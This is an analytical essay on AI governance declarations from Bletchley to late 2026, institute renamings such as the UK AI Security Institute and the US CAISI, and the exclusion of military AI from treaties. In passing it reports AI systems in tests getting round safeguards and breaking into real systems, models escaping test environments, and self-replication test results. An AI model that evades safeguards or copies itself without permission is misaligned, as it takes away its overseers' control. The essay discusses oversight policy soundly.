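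On 21 September, as that week began, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal with other leaders. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is only 238 words long and unusually direct. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", the leaders wrote. They asked for three things:

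- companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks
- governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds

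The harms differ from Bletchley's, and they are now described as having already happened. In 2023 governments wrote about what might arise. Seven months after New Delhi, 22 leaders signed a statement that "we have seen" AI systems get round the safeguards in tests, make use of security flaws and break into "real-world systems". A delegate in New Delhi could still treat such behaviour as hypothetical, or at least leave it to the experts.

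Those 22 came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and France were not on the list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l’IA* noted France's absence in its headline.

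Of the 20 countries on the list, 16 had also signed the Paris statement of 2025; the other four were Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova and Türkiye. Mostly the same governments, some of them under the same leaders, accepted one mention of "risks" in February 2025 and asked for mandatory testing in September 2026. The language of danger therefore returned without a more worried set of states taking over the drafting. The comparison does not show whether events or the words of others changed these governments' positions.

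### The Paris declaration of November 2026

France was absent from the Call, but this soon stopped looking like indifference. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and company heads, many of them by video, and the meeting produced a declaration that was published under different titles. The Élysée called it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands called it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

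In 2026 the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse in the cyber domain and in "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Governments had come close to this wording at Bletchley, with "issues of control relating to alignment", but now they used the technical terms directly.

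The promises under the declaration's three headings vary in firmness, and the verbs show it:

| Subject | Who is to act | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | All signatories | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository |
| Independent testing | Developers | They commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
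| Shutdown | Developers | They commit to install fail-safe mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
| Removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | They "acknowledge the risk" |
| Incident reporting | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | They commit to offer secure, confidential channels |

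The bold heading on incident reporting describes the signatories as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the paragraph below it they only recognise the value of such measures. The promise on evaluation is stronger, although it has no date and the word "non-sensitive" lets each signatory decide which findings to hold back.

The shutdown promise is probably the most specific commitment that AI companies have signed in one of these declarations. It applies while a company is still training a model, before the public has heard of it. But it covers only operations "within their control", so a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then run) has no obligation to shut down other people's copies.

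CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories did not agree on any shared risk limits. A company must be able to shut a model down, but nobody has settled when it would have to do so.

The language of prosperity also remained. The signatories said they aimed to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and the text uses "adoption" four times, as often as "safety". They wanted clear rules on who pays for large-scale damage partly to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". This is close to the OECD's old argument for trustworthy AI.

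The list of signatories kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had joined the Call for Control. It also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

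Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025, when the text had little on danger, but signed there in 2026. The United States had signed in New Delhi but did not sign in Paris in 2026, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Since 2025, the United States has stayed out of leaders' texts that include "safety" and joined those that don't, except for the diluted 2025 Paris statement, which it also declined. China signed in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi, but signed neither of the autumn's appeals. The two governments with the most advanced developers on their territory have therefore not endorsed the revived safety language, although several American companies have.

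Even a single text can vary. The French and Dutch versions list "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as areas for urgent results, while Canada's version omits verification. Ottawa may have posted a slightly earlier draft. But verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping their promises, is one of the hardest subjects in any agreement resembling arms control, so a nervous delegation might well query the word.

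The official French title on the Élysée's page, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has the single word *sécurité* where the English has "safety and security". French can separate the two, and the opening sentence asks for AI that is *sûre* and *sécurisée*. But *sécurité* on its own in a title covers both, much as the Chinese *anquan* does. UN News later called it the "Paris Call for AI Security" in English, so "safety" was lost in translation.

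### What the word counts show

Counting words across these texts helps check the impression that "safety" vanished and returned. The figures below are uses per 1,000 words in the body of each text, without titles and signatures. "Safety" leaves out "safe", and "risk" includes the plural and compounds such as "risk-based". In the Paris declaration of 2026, for example, "safety" occurs 4 times in 877 words, or 4.6 times per 1,000 words.

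| Text | States that signed | "safety" per 1,000 words | "risk" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | about 11 | about 16 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| G7 prosperity statement, June 2025 | 7 | 0 | at least one use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86, later about 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 | 12.6 | 21.0 |
| Paris, November 2026 | 6, later 18 | 4.6 | 14.8 |

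"Safety" is slightly more frequent in the 2025 Paris text, which many people read as a turn away from safety, than in the 2026 Paris text, which marks its return. The difference is less than one use of the word, so it means nothing in itself, but it shows that the word is a poor gauge of this shift. "Risk" is a much better one, as it is nearly twelve times as frequent in the 2026 text.

The counts also include uses unrelated to the subject. "Security" occurs twice in the Paris declaration of 2026, once in "Security Council". "Control" occurs four times, but one is in the title of the Call for Control and another refers to operations that developers control. The other two are about losing control of AI, which is still two more than in 2025. In a text as short as the Call for Control, one more use of a counted word would add 4.2 to the rate.

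Published figures differ. One count gives 82 uses of "safety" for Bletchley, but the declaration itself has about a dozen in some 1,100 words, so that count must have included other documents. These were probably papers that the British hosts published around the summit, such as the chair's summary and the statement on safety testing. Much of the total would then come from the name of the event, the AI Safety Summit.

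The table also suggests that texts focused on risk have not won wide agreement since Bletchley. The two texts with the most signatories cover risk the least, while the two from autumn 2026 cover it at length and have few signatories. At Bletchley, by contrast, the United States and China both signed a text about catastrophic harm. Six texts are too few to establish a rule, and the autumn texts are still open to new signatures.

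### Barbados, November 2026

The UN's Special Summit on AI Safety met in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

Xinhua's English service, in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), describes the result as the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity". It attributes the text to the summit as a whole and names no signatories. The Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. This request is closer to New Delhi's focus than to Bletchley's, even though the title includes "AI Safety".

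Guterres himself made the requests that resemble Bletchley's. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He warned of cyberattacks, systems that behave in ways their developers did not expect, and "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies. He also asked countries to agree on common terminology, which seems reasonable because the adjectives in international texts on AI had been changing for three years.

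The Finnish government saw the summit as a continuation of September's Call for Control. Its minister Lulu Ranne said the meeting had heeded that appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The day before, a brief on capacity-building from the UN's scientific panel had reported that AI models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can also be less safe in them. To know how well and how safely a model works for its citizens, a government has to be able to test it in their language, so on this argument funding for capacity also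 serves safety.

This answers the quarrel of 2025 better than either side did, but it stretches the meanings of "safety" and "control". "Safety" now covers both a chatbot's mistakes in a creole and a model that evades shutdown, and tests for one would not detect the other. "Control" has become similarly broad. When an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency, she agreed and said it had to be "a condition of the sale". Such a switch would cut off Barbados's access to a model, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

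## What changed when AI safety institutes were renamed?

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States both launched one in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. By the end of 2025, both governments had dropped "safety" from their office's name, and so had the international network the two offices belonged to. These renamings are the closest thing in the history of these texts to a before-and-after test of whether an office's work changes with its wording.

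### Britain: from "safety" to "security"

The British institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The government put £100 million into it in April 2023 and later called it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, as the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, so its wording cannot have produced the institute, although British officials were preparing both in the same months.

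Early in 2024, about three months after it was renamed, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had been operating for almost eight months, counting from its start as the taskforce. It had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

The taskforce's job narrowed when it became a "safety" institute. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the institute took over the research and testing, and the department kept the rest. The institute no longer had to promote AI, which fits the idea that wording shapes governance. But ministers chose the name and the division of work together, so nobody can say which led to which.

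Donelan gave the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast-moving AI. In its founding paper, UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four things for it to evaluate:

- abilities that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks
- effects on society, including bias
- the safety and security of the systems themselves
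- loss of control

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is inconsistent about what else changed. It quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", but also describes a new team and the removal of a subject from that work. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, in the UK Parliament statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers wrote that the same two aims "will continue to be" a guide.

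The institute's new team works with the Home Office on criminal misuse, beginning with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It dropped bias as a subject, and Kyle's ministry announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Critics took the renaming as a change of mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) cited the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that bias had been "explicitly cut out" of the scope, after an earlier government had promised that the institute would address such harms. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, however, said in the press release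 that its focus "from the start has been on security".

The institute's later work allows a check on both.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Renaming announcement, 2025 | Work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Continued; separate biosecurity laboratory announced |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Continued, with regular comparisons of models |
| Loss of control | Listed | Not mentioned | Grew |
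| Fraud and child abuse images | No team of its own | Listed, with a new team | Joint research with the Home Office |
| Persuasion | Part of effects on society | Not mentioned | Large published study |
| Bias | Part of effects on society | Excluded | Nothing among the featured research |

Loss of control is the clearest example of the institute continuing work that the announcement of its new name left out. Kyle's announcement covered weapons, hacking, fraud and abuse images, all of which need a human wrongdoer. It did not mention systems that escape their operators' control. Yet in April 2025, two months after the change, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report*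 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, a two-year series it would not have had if it had dropped the subject. The tests used simplified settings, and a model that passes them could still fail in real conditions.

By November 2026, the institute's main message to the government was that AI could outpace human control. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. An MP who questioned him posted a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). It shows that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times,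 2026) reports that the institute also judged current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Work on cyberattacks, which fits the new name, also continued. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website featured a comparison of closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap is roughly how much warning defenders have before anyone can use a new ability.

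The persuasion study fits the institute's new name least. Its researchers tested how well chatbots can change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults and published the results in *Science*. The study belongs to an older research area, effects on society, rather than to weapons, hacking or crime. The institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, for that area when it still had "safety" in its name.

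The institute's staff continued working on two subjects that the renaming announcement had left out, and apparently dropped bias, which it had ruled out. The UN panel has likewise taken up loss of control without being told to. But Britain's institute is only one office, and bias was never the centre of its work. Hogarth's account is also mostly right about the years before 2025, so "security" looks more like a description of what the institute was already doing than an instruction. The critics are right about bias and about the new defence and police partners. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the institute does for those partners, because it would not publish classified work.

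The biggest changes since 2023 came without a name change. GOV.UK now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while the institute's own website still describes it as a directorate of the science department. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

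The institute received new tasks in November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, offer companies independent evaluation of their models, and lend its expertise to other countries. These are mandates, with money and a deadline, and the word attached to them was "control". Burnham seems to use the terms loosely. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI *safety* from Britain's G20 presidency, and he thanked Sunak for establishing the AI *Security* Institute, which Sunak had named the AI Safety Institute.

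### The United States: two new names

The American institute began inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and was already testing for security risks before it was renamed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its original job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and how well the model's safeguards held up.

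On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His department described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CIO Dive quoted Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

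Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the renamed centre was instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. "Demonstrable" may be the most important adjective in these instructions. A test can demonstrate that a model helps someone find a software flaw, but in mid-2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that people might lose control of a model that did not yet exist. An official who read the word strictly could therefore leave that risk out of the centre's work.

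Commentators immediately disagreed about what the renaming meant. Carvao (2025) wrote that "language is never neutral" and saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The clearest evidence for Carvao comes from a presentation that NIST (2026) gave that March. It listed five focus areas for the centre:

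- helping AI spread through the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Three of the five items on the list are about markets and rivalry. The other two are about security, and both aim to protect American AI. No item covers harm to people from AI systems or loss of control. The office's instructions changed much more than they did in the British case.

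MacKenzie has a good case on the tests. In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Officials also renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's directions. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the centre to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The clearest addition was the study of foreign models. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. One would expect an office assigned to track China to look for such a result, but the finding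 may still be true.

The centre has also moved back towards the risks that the 2025 wording left out. NIST has issued practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, a topic close to loss of control. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

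What the centre stopped doing is publishing its findings on particular systems. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described an office in poor shape:

- It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.
- The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April.
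- His successor resigned after a few months.
- Officials recently asked staff to report informally to an office of the White House.

The successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The word "innovation" caused none of that. An office still called the AI Safety Institute would probably have struggled too on $10 million and without a permanent director. The administration had changed its AI policy months before it changed the name, so the new name reflected a decision already made.

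The White House gave its largest new testing task to other agencies rather than the centre. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which assigned the classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security department's cyber agency. They consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA would both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Cybersecurity had been first on Lutnick's list of risks for the centre, but naming it in the mandate did not secure the centre this work.

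A bill would give the centre a firmer footing. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a proposal by Representative Jay Obernolte to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). (Roll Call's headline calls it an AI security center and the Associated Press's calls it a center for AI safety, so the official name has not caught on even with reporters.)

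By late October the centre had changed its name again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research, the phrase from June 2025, but now uses "SI" instead of "AI".

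The 2026 renaming is a useful control because it changed the centre's vocabulary but not its task. In 2025 the centre's instructions changed along with its name, and its work partly changed to match. The 2026 wording is far more dramatic and, read literally, would have the centre study machines that outthink people, but there is no sign so far that its work has changed in response.

### The network: from "safety" to "measurement"

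The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

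In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a "re-focus", and CADE reported it as a change in both mandate and name. MLex's headline was *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

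One apparent practical reason for the change is that neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute, so the old title no longer described the two members with the most testing experience. An American government hostile to talk of safety could also accept the word "measurement", and the United States did stay in the network.

In line with its new name, the network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores without a human examiner. The US agency NIST announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members met again in Seoul and issued a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Testing had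 been one of the network's four original aims, so the new name mostly reflected the area where members were making progress.

This hardly amounts to a change of mandate, because the members do the work with their own staff and money. The only new task was coordinating the network, which went to Britain.

The new name may still have lost something, because "measurement" leaves open what to measure, while "safety" makes clear that the purpose is to find dangers. In AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network describes its work as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption", which is the OECD's reasoning from 2019. An agreed method for automated tests would work equally well for measuring how dangerous a model is or how useful it is to a bank. The name would matter if members had to choose between the two, but nothing they have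 published suggests that they have faced that choice yet.

### The institutes that kept "safety"

Other governments kept the word, and their institutes could serve as a comparison group if they were more alike.

| Country | Name | Origin | Main tasks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024, inside a government IT agency | Evaluation methods and standards, guides for testers |
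| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a university's Digital Trust Centre, opened in 2022 | Research on testing, safe model design and content checks |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024, with C$50 million over five years | Funding university research and government-led projects |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024, inside a state electronics research institute | Evaluation, policy research, international cooperation |
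| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025, as a hub linking universities | Research on bias, deepfakes and other harms in Indian settings |

Singapore, like Britain, renamed an existing body. The government relabelled a centre with "trust" in its name as a safety institute when other countries were opening theirs. Japan has concentrated on guidance for testers, which is close to what the network now does under "measurement".

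The Canadian case is the nearest to a matched pair with Britain's. Canada kept "safety", Britain moved to "security", and both institutes then backed the Alignment Project. The two names did not prevent the same research on loss of control. (Canada's institute also abbreviates to CAISI, as the American centre did until this autumn, so for over a year the same five letters stood for "safety" in Ottawa and "standards" in Washington.)

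India shows how little the word "safety" determines by itself. Its institute is not on the network's list of members, and it supports research on reducing bias, which Britain ruled out when it gave up the word. A year after announcing the institute, the Indian government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration contains neither "safety" nor "risk", but the institute kept its name.

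## When does AI count as a matter of peace and security?

Britain's AI institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name but went on testing much the same models. The language of security has more effect in treaties, laws and UN resolutions, because drafters use it to limit what a text covers. Many of the main texts on AI do not cover the armed forces, and the European ones can exclude the intelligence services too.

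### Four exclusions

| Text | Wording | What the drafters left out |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development (2024) | Covers AI systems "in the non-military domain" | Military systems, without defining them |
| General Assembly resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (2025) | The same limit, extended to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" | Military AI as a subject for either body |
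| Council of Europe convention (2024) | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside it; parties "shall not be required" to apply it to national security | Defence in every case, national security if a government so chooses |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Such systems, whoever runs them, private contractors included |

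The differences show up with a real product. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition program to a city's police, a civilian intelligence service and an army. The police come under both the AI Act and the convention, while the army is outside all four texts. The intelligence service is outside the AI Act if it uses the program only for national security. Its government may also leave it out of the convention, as long as the service respects international law. But the service isn't military, so the UN wording does not obviously exclude it. (This costs the service nothing, since the UN texts impose no duties on it.)

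The AI Act exempts AI systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to a recital, a system built for an army comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. A language model that a company sells to both banks and a defence ministry therefore stays under the Act, except where the ministry uses it exclusively for defence.

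The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence in a sentence taken almost word for word from the organisation's 1949 statute, which says that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of its work. This may be the oldest agreed language in any AI text. The convention's exemption for national security is a newer compromise, which governments wanted for their intelligence services and human rights groups opposed.

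The EU exempted military, defence and national security uses from its AI Act partly because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and the member governments, with France among the most insistent, added defence and national security. The lawmakers also wrote that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This left the subject to negotiators who had been discussing it for years without agreeing on a rule.

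At the UN, the exclusion of military AI came from the American sponsors of the 2024 resolution. The ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Associated Press that the resolution aimed for a shared approach to AI, particularly in support of the 2030 development goals, according to a caption in the Dumas Clarion (2024). The United States had launched its own political declaration on the military use of AI a year earlier, so it had little reason to let 193 states negotiate about American weapons. China kept the same exclusion in the resolution on capacity-building that it sponsored in July 2024. The exclusion probably survived more because it suited both leading military powers in AI than because drafters copied it from earlier texts.

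These clauses also affect what people count as AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, summarises the UN's work. It lists five texts that the General Assembly adopted, and none of them is a disarmament resolution.

### What military AI got instead

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person intervening. A formal group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 and works by consensus, so any state can block the result.

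The campaigners' phrase is "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has never quite become agreed language, because each government has a preferred version:

- The US defence department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The Geneva group's working draft combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".
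- Türkiye asked for "appropriate human involvement", according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025).
- China wants humans to keep the final decision, as its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026, according to 谭.

A commander could meet a requirement for "judgment" by choosing the area and time before launching a weapon that then picks its own targets, while "control" seems to require that someone can still stop it. China's position is narrower than it sounds, because one of the features of an unacceptable weapon that China listed in a 2022 working paper was that nobody could switch it off after launch, and few armies would want such a weapon.

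*Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Security Council by researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that states help to form customary international law when they repeat "meaningful human control" in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports. Customary law is unwritten and binds states because they follow it and believe they must. Repetition does make the opposite position harder to defend in public, but custom also depends on what states do, and their conduct is moving the other way. In August 2026, a Russian drone that seemed to be using AI chose its own target and killed three Ukrainians, according to an academic quoted in Borenstein and Peltz's (2026) Associated Press report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

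SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025) reports that Guterres had asked for a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons without human control. The Geneva group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Governments still had no treaty on 24 November, five weeks before Guterres's deadline. That day he told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' live report of the debate, *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

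States tired of the consensus rule took autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and can vote. In 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, with the United States in favour. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for another, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. The Assembly cannot compel either country to act, so the votes have done more to show how isolated the opponents are than to change their positions.

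In December 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which the civilian texts had excluded. They asked the Secretary-General for a report on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", to avoid duplicating the Geneva talks. A year later the Assembly added informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes these processes as recurring, so by late 2026 the UN was discussing military AI regularly but had no dedicated body with its own experts or inspectors.

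The same two governments had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The word "responsible" implies that armed forces will use AI and shifts the discussion to how they should use it, which makes the meetings easier to attend than talks about a ban. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, this time without China. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Since the REAIM texts demand very little, this suggests that modest wording may not be enough to keep the large powers involved.

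### What falls between the tracks

A decision-support system is software that analyzes drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images and proposes targets to an officer. South Korea listed these systems alongside weapons in its stated aims for a Security Council debate in September 2025. They don't fit the Geneva talks well, because a person approves each strike. But an officer who approves a long list of targets, spending a few seconds on each, has still formally made every decision. The Center on International Cooperation warns that decisions to strike are becoming "automated or opaque" and that commanders may give up responsibility for them.

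The EU exempts decision-support systems when only armed forces use them, and the UN's scientific panel is supposed to leave out military uses. The Dutch and South Korean resolution and the REAIM texts do cover these systems. Diplomats therefore discuss them at some length, but nobody outside the armed forces has the task of checking how often they are wrong.

General-purpose models pose a different problem because they begin as civilian products. Suppose a safety institute tests a model before release, and a defence ministry then buys it and retrains it on military data. The institute's tests may be a poor guide to how the retrained version behaves. The EU exemption applies to systems used "with or without modification" for defence, so European regulators would have no right to examine the retrained model. The ministry may test it carefully, but other governments would have to rely on the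 ministry's account of those tests.

The scope clauses also classify AI systems by who uses them, but some of the worst dangers do not depend on the user. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is civilian software in civilian hands, and so is a model that breaks out of a company's test environment. The civilian texts exclude neither case, but hardly anything in them is binding. France raised both kinds of case at the UN Security Council, which can issue binding orders.

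### How frontier models reached the Security Council

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether something is a threat to the peace, and it can then impose measures that bind every member state. The Council therefore has no clause defining which AI risks it can address, and its limits are political, above all the veto.

According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024. Council members also arranged informal sessions, including one on disinformation and hate speech and another on using "safe, inclusive, and trustworthy" AI for peace.

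In those years, speakers mostly treated AI as a tool that people use. In December 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that AI could threaten international peace, and his examples were hackers and repressive regimes, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. At the same meeting, the British delegate, Kariuki, gave a statement titled *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. He thanked Washington for its leadership on AI governance and credited it with the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. South Korea's open debate of September 2025 lasted three days because so many countries wanted to speak.

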